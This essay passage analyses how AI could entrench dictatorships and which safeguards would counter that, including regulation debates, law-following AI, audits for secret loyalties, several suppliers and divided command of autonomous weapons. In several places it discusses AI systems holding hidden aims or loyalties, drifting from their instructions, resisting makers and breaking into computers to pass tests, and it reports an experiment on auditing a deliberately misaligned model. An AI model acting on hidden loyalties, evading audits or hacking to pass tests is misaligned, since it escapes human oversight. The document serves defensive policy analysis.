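Closing most of these ways out would make a dictatorship last longer, but not necessarily forever. Suppose a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, the regime would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving 50 years, but less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07 percent throughout. The difference between a long dictatorship and a permanent one might not matter to people who would spend most of their lives under either, but it matters a great deal to whether AI could settle humanity's whole future.

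Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split each route to disaster into steps and require a separate argument for each one. For humans to lose power permanently, they must first hand important decisions to AI, then lose real influence, and finally lose every realistic way of regaining it. Evidence that people are delegating a lot to AI supports only the first step, because they may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them, or reform the institutions that use them. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole sequence.

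The same standard applies to power in the hands of a few people. A large share of the world's chips, or even a successful coup, doesn't show that a regime will be permanent unless somebody explains why rivals, insiders and the public would all fail to correct it. Stead and Hobbs include that failure in their definition of extreme concentration, so anyone who uses their term has to explain it. The explanation for insiders and the public is that obedient machines would do the work that people can now refuse to do. Kulveit and colleagues add another for the slower route, where each institution that might correct the others has also stopped depending on people. The explanation for foreign rivals is much weaker, because it requires one group to gain a lead over the whole world and keep it.

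Permanence also requires machines that never drift from their instructions. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that this is impossible, because no agent or set of values could stay coherent enough to remain a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single power that controls the whole world. The essay treats the difficulties alignment researchers have met as evidence that alignment can't be achieved. If that is right, the institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would eventually drift from its instructions, and a dictator's plan to rule through it after his death would eventually fail.

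The possibility that a regime's machines could drift from its founder's values is a serious objection to lock-in by a particular ruler, but it is less reassuring for the ruler's subjects than it seems. The regime might then serve nobody, or serve the machines' own goals. Past dictatorships could give way to something better because the people who had staffed the ministries, farms and power stations were still there to run them. After long rule by machines, the regime could collapse and leave nobody who knew how to take over.

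## What would limit domination, and could safety rules make it worse?

If obedient machines would make a ruler very hard to remove, people have to limit his power before he gets them. Some measures that make AI safer could make this harder, because they give power to whoever runs them. An agency that licenses AI developers can refuse a licence to a company that criticises the government. Secrecy that keeps dangerous methods from terrorists also keeps them from journalists, legislators and courts.

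Suppose a company trains a model that can break into almost any computer. Publishing the weights would let criminals use it, while restricting it to the chief executive would keep it from criminals but give him an ability that nobody else has. In its study of coups, Forethought instead recommends sharing the model first with people who secure critical systems, so that they can repair weaknesses, and having several independent bodies monitor its use. Every extra user might leak or abuse the model, so this plan would slightly increase the risk of misuse but greatly reduce the risk of a coup.

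### The case for central control

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. If one person in 10 million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 of them worldwide, and police who stopped 99 percent would still miss eight.

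Bostrom doubts that humanity could stop inventing things or make everyone harmless. If someone invented a technology that would by default destroy civilization, the world might therefore need extremely effective policing and, for dangers from states, some form of world government. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers when somebody seems to be building a weapon.

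Bostrom does not propose introducing the tags, but he thinks his hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen surveillance and global government. He thinks people must weigh that reason against the risk that a despot would take control of both. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that anyone could make at home and nobody could defend against, but much less persuasive where defenders can keep up, for instance by fixing software flaws before criminals exploit them.

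### The case against

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, argued against licensing in "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023). He reasoned that a general-purpose model is like a pen or a computer, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. A strict safety standard for models would in practice stop companies from releasing them in full. The companies would keep full access, while everyone else had a restricted service or nothing. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, those few companies would then be far more powerful than the rest of society, and people who wanted power would try to take control of them. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and let people defend themselves with AI.

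Bostrom and Howard both take very powerful AI seriously, but they differ over whether to fear many possible attackers more than a few possible rulers. The answer depends largely on how well people can defend themselves. Howard's rules on use would deter a fraudster, whom police can catch later, but enforcing them after someone had released a deadly virus would be too late to prevent the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor add practical objections in "AI as Normal Technology". Limiting who can have powerful AI gets harder every year, because the knowledge spreads and the cost of building a given model falls. Restrictions meant to prevent accidents could also make an accident much larger if thousands of products depend on the few remaining models and share their flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen society's defences, which would still help if a dangerous model leaked.

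This conflict would be sharpest in a single national AI project. Forethought accepts that such a project could end the race between companies, pay for more safety work and protect models from theft. But no rival would have AI good enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary. In that case, it would want courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to the project's models.

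Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. Under it, the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb without the other's consent. The agreement is also a warning, because Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when the United States had the bomb and Britain did not.

### Whom would Amodei's plan empower?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI. He wants companies to slow down, but he thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. The middle column below draws partly on summaries in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

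| Proposal | Whom it would empower | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a company trains, uses or releases a new frontier model | Companies, which write the assessments, and officials or evaluators who see the confidential parts | Independent auditors, if the standard is hard to game |
| Tests by an agency or licensed testers, with a government power to block models | The agency | Courts, and the procedure that Congress lays down |
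| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | The evaluators, and whoever licenses or pays them | Conflict-of-interest rules and competing evaluators |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one | The agency, which could extend the wait, and rivals that are behind | Congress, by capping the extension |
| Safety standards that rise with a model's abilities | The agency that sets the thresholds | Courts and Congress |

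The agency appears in most rows. Amodei suggests a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The criticism is fair, because a president could use the power to block models against a company that refused him something, as Anthropic refused the Department of War.

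But the president already has a version of this power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship, and that the company said it had about 90 minutes' warning. Informal negotiations ended the restrictions within weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A law with published criteria and a right to sue could therefore leave officials with less freedom than they have now, if it replaced these improvised powers instead of adding to them.

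An agency's power would depend on details such as whether its tests had a deadline. A deadline stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely by never finishing their tests, but it also weakens the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a government centre must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and a developer may release the model if the centre misses its deadline. A centre with too few staff to meet its deadlines would then offer no protection. A better compromise might let the agency extend the deadline once, with reasons that a judge could review.

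The waiting period could limit domination as well as accidents. If a company's AI could build a better successor every 30 days, and each successor immediately started on the next, the company would produce about 12 generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 120 days and reduce the number of generations to three, which would give rivals and inspectors time to catch up. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. But a law that exempted government laboratories would give the lead to whoever controlled them.

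Embedded evaluators might also notice an executive planting a secret loyalty, if looking for one were part of their job. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June covered biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development. That list does not include people seizing power. Limited access is also a problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, in order to protect trade secrets.

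Two of Amodei's earlier proposals deal with domination more directly. Coin Insider reported that in June he called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing, and for Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from brokers. Both would restrain the government, whereas the November principles mostly restrain AI companies.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made that charge against Amodei's November plan. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses with many small custom models could not, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

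A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent. But most small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's June framework applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, has even higher thresholds for its strictest duties, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by licensed outsiders. Exemptions also carry a risk, because a small developer can still publish a dangerous model.

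Sacks's complaint about the evaluators is harder to dismiss. In September he wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Amodei had named it as a possible evaluator. Few people outside the companies understand these systems, and many of those who do have worked or studied together. An evaluator who shares a company's outlook might overlook its abuses or judge its rivals more harshly. The FRONTIER Act would introduce conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly review of the market for evaluators. Public funding for several competing evaluators would help more.

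Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Congress took away that control in 1978, while the FAA kept certifying aircraft. Flying stayed safe and new airlines entered the market. An AI regulator can likewise test models without deciding who may compete, so the law should require it to approve any model that meets a published standard.

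Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission since they led the field, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic has slowed down somewhat, delaying work on its next model for at least six weeks. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, so even an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not have been enough. A wider agreement could break competition law, and Sacks called the idea a cartel.

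Sacks also predicts that officials with the power to approve models would demand changes to the models' answers, leading to a surveillance and censorship state. A law could reduce that danger by limiting the approving agency to named physical and security risks and forbidding it to consider the political content of a model's answers. Yet Sacks defended the administration's case the day after the June order against Anthropic. That order gave the company less protection than most of the bills he opposes would.

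Anthropic listed its shares two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, so readers have good reason to ask how his plan would affect its profits. But he did reject one obvious favour to the industry, because he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the new rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter ones. No new federal law had followed by early December. Democrats won the midterm elections, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

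### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues argue in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Scruples or the risk of prison may keep a human official from breaking the law, but an AI agent has neither restraint unless its designers supply one. The four lawyers want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, even though the agents are not legal persons. They would also require proof that an agent follows the law before a government uses it in important work.

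An AI agent required to obey the law would refuse if a benefits official ordered it to stop paying people who had joined a lawful protest. The same rule could restrain a president. It would also help with accidents, since agents that obeyed the law would not break into other companies' computers to pass a test.

A ruler could get around a requirement that AI agents follow the law by changing the law or by controlling what counts as the law. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods were not torture. The department withdrew its main opinion two years later, after interrogators had relied on the advice. An AI agent that relied on the president's own lawyers to interpret the law would have accepted their advice, so its designers would have to make it follow independent courts.

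Perfect obedience to the law can also be terrible. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and some Northern juries and crowds refused to cooperate. A police force of machines that always followed the law would have returned every fugitive it found.

Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons never fire on citizens at home, which would leave uprisings to human soldiers alone. A machine could apply this rule without settling a constitutional dispute, but the rule has an exception for foreign invaders, which would tempt a ruler to describe protesters as foreign agents.

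### Company rules on seizures of power

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

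These rules restrain customers more than Anthropic. Claude may refuse to take part, but it should not deceive the company, sabotage its work or resist retraining. There is a good reason for this, since a model that fought its makers whenever it judged them illegitimate could cause the loss of control that people fear. But it also means that leaders who took over the company could train a more obedient model. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

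In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

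OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey by asking what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable fear of its own power. But a model faithful to the intentions of a president planning a coup is dangerous, so much depends on whether OpenAI keeps its promises about persecution and surveillance. OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective, which would rule out the slanted advice in the story about Apex. That promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products, but not everything that other companies build with its models.

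Either company could rewrite its rules, and anyone who stole a model could train it to ignore them. Forethought therefore wants companies to write such rules into their government contracts and enforce them technically, so that neither the company nor the government can change them alone.

### Looking for secret loyalties

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty can examine a model's training data, question it in thousands of staged situations, or study its internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic tested such methods by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Auditors therefore need the access the first three had. But the experiment tested only one hidden aim, so it can't show that auditors would find a loyalty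 that a much better AI had helped to conceal.

Companies can also make loyalties harder to plant. Forethought recommends that different teams control different stages of training and that several people review all the code. After training, the company would calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one value, and store copies of it in several safe places. Regularly checking the weights against the fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty planted during training, before the fingerprint was made.

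These measures restrain executives, spies and disloyal employees. But a chief executive could undo them by replacing the separate teams with one AI workforce that answers to him. Forethought therefore wants humans to keep control of the separate stages even after AI can do all the work. Audits would do little to stop a president who openly demands obedient systems.

### Several suppliers and divided command

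If an army buys its robots from several suppliers, one company's hidden influence reaches only some of them. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With one supplier, the whole army has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. With three, the chance that all are corrupt is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

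Buying from several suppliers therefore makes betrayal by some of an army's robots more likely, but betrayal by all of them very unlikely. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the loyal robots would resist the disloyal ones, since coups have succeeded when most of an army did nothing. The suppliers must also use different AI models, because robots from different factories could all turn disloyal together if they ran the same one.

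Who made the robots would not matter if a head of government commanded all of them, so Forethought would also divide command. Human officers could each control a small group of weapons, or large groups could require several people's approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. These rules restrain both presidents and generals, but either could try to fill the posts with loyalists or argue that an emergency leaves no time for several approvals. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Anyone who held the only switch could disable the government's defenders, so control of it would need to be divided too.

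### Giving legislatures and courts a say

Legislators can't restrain a government's use of AI if they learn about it only afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* sets out a plan for Congress to ban certain government uses of AI by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to describe the system, its users and its safeguards, and Congress would then vote on an ordinary bill to allow it.

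The default matters because the president can veto bills. If a law let presidents deploy such systems freely, Congress would usually need two thirds of both houses to withdraw that permission, whereas under a ban the president would need a majority of both houses to get it. But a president whose party controls Congress might get every exception he asked for, and one who defied the ban could be stopped only if judges ruled against him and officials obeyed the judges.

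Forethought would also give legislators access to advanced AI. It wants all parties to have AI systems that are good at political strategy, so that opponents could see how a president might exploit a gap in the law. An opposition that depended on the government for this access could lose it in a crisis, so the legislature would do better to buy its own.

### Competition law and rights of appeal

Competition law can preserve several suppliers by blocking mergers and forbidding dominant companies to shut out rivals. It restrains companies but not governments, and a large company may become too powerful for it to restrain or lobby against its enforcement. It can also get in the way of safety if it stops companies from agreeing to slow AI development together. A sensible exemption for such agreements would cover only published safety limits, expire after a fixed time and exclude prices and customers.

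Ramzanali and Lenhart want one expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection, because the same companies often dominate AI, cloud computing and search. A single agency would notice connections that separate regulators miss. American railways were regulated this way, with one commission enforcing both safety rules and freight rates. But anyone who captured the agency would gain influence over all three areas at once.

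Rights of appeal protect individuals against automated decisions, but only if the government applies a ruling to everyone in the same position. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt programme used an automated calculation to demand repayments from welfare claimants. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, which made many of them appear to have been overpaid. A tribunal found in individual cases that this was not a lawful basis for a debt. An appeal by the government would have led to a binding judgment, but it did not appeal and kept pursuing everyone else until 2019. By then it had wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people.

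### What if a leader removes the safeguards?

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects the safeguards to lower the risk substantially. The leader would need another party's consent to remove some of them, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically. Others will be harder to abandon if they impose little burden and people understand why they exist. Safeguards may also keep a leader from ever considering a coup by removing easy opportunities for one.

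Removing a safeguard can also serve as a warning. A president who cancelled the army's second supplier would have to give a reason, and opponents could respond while the army still depended on human soldiers. Such warnings work poorly against a leader who removes one safeguard a year, each with a plausible excuse, so laws should state in advance which changes need the legislature's approval.

Agreement on limits will probably be easiest before anyone knows who will benefit. A governing party that expects to lose an election some day has reason to limit what the next president can do with AI. Once one group has machines that obey it, it no longer needs an agreement with the others.

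### What does the law require now?

The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with safety and fundamental rights. It bans some tools of control, including social scoring and AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and generally need approval from a court or independent authority. But the Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, which matter most in a coup.

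Makers of the most capable general models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that companies must always examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is not one of them, although companies must consider other serious risks to society.

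EU data protection law generally lets people demand human review of important decisions made entirely by machine. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions involving high-risk AI systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems until as late as December 2027.

American law offers less protection. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but an employee who discovered a secret loyalty might struggle to show that it meets the law's definition of such a risk, which is based on deaths and property damage. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the army for policing, with exceptions that include the Insurrection Act. The 1878 act punishes people who give unlawful orders but does not require a robot to refuse them. A president can pardon subordinates, and in 2024 the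 Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

In September 2026, leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company can choose its own evaluator because the accord does not set up a common government-appointed one, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord covers weapons, hacking and alignment but does not limit what a president may do with AI.

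None of these laws requires a company to test whether its AI would help overthrow a government, and none limits how many autonomous weapons one person may command. Competition law comes closest to targeting concentrated power, but it applies only to markets.

### Which measures address which danger?

| Measure | Mainly addresses | Effect on domination |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability tests and accident investigations | Accidents | Little, since a dictator's system can pass |
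| Licensing developers or restricting open models | Accidents and misuse | Can increase it by leaving AI to fewer people |
| A single national project | Accidents and misuse | Increases it unless several institutions share control |
| A government power to block models | Accidents and misuse | Restrains companies but strengthens officials |
| A waiting period before AI helps build its successor | Both | Slows a runaway leader if it also binds governments |
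| Embedded evaluators | Both | Helps if they must look for abuses of power |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Both | Restrains officials while courts stay independent |
| Audits for hidden aims | Both | Restrains company leaders more than presidents |
| Several suppliers with different AI | Both | Makes it hard to corrupt a whole army |
| Rights of appeal | Both | Restrains officials if rulings apply to everyone |
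| Company rules against seizures of power | Domination | Restrains customers more than the company |
| Divided command of autonomous weapons | Domination | Restrains presidents and generals |
| Legislative approval of government AI | Domination | Restrains a president who lacks a compliant majority |
| Competition law | Domination | Restrains companies but not governments |
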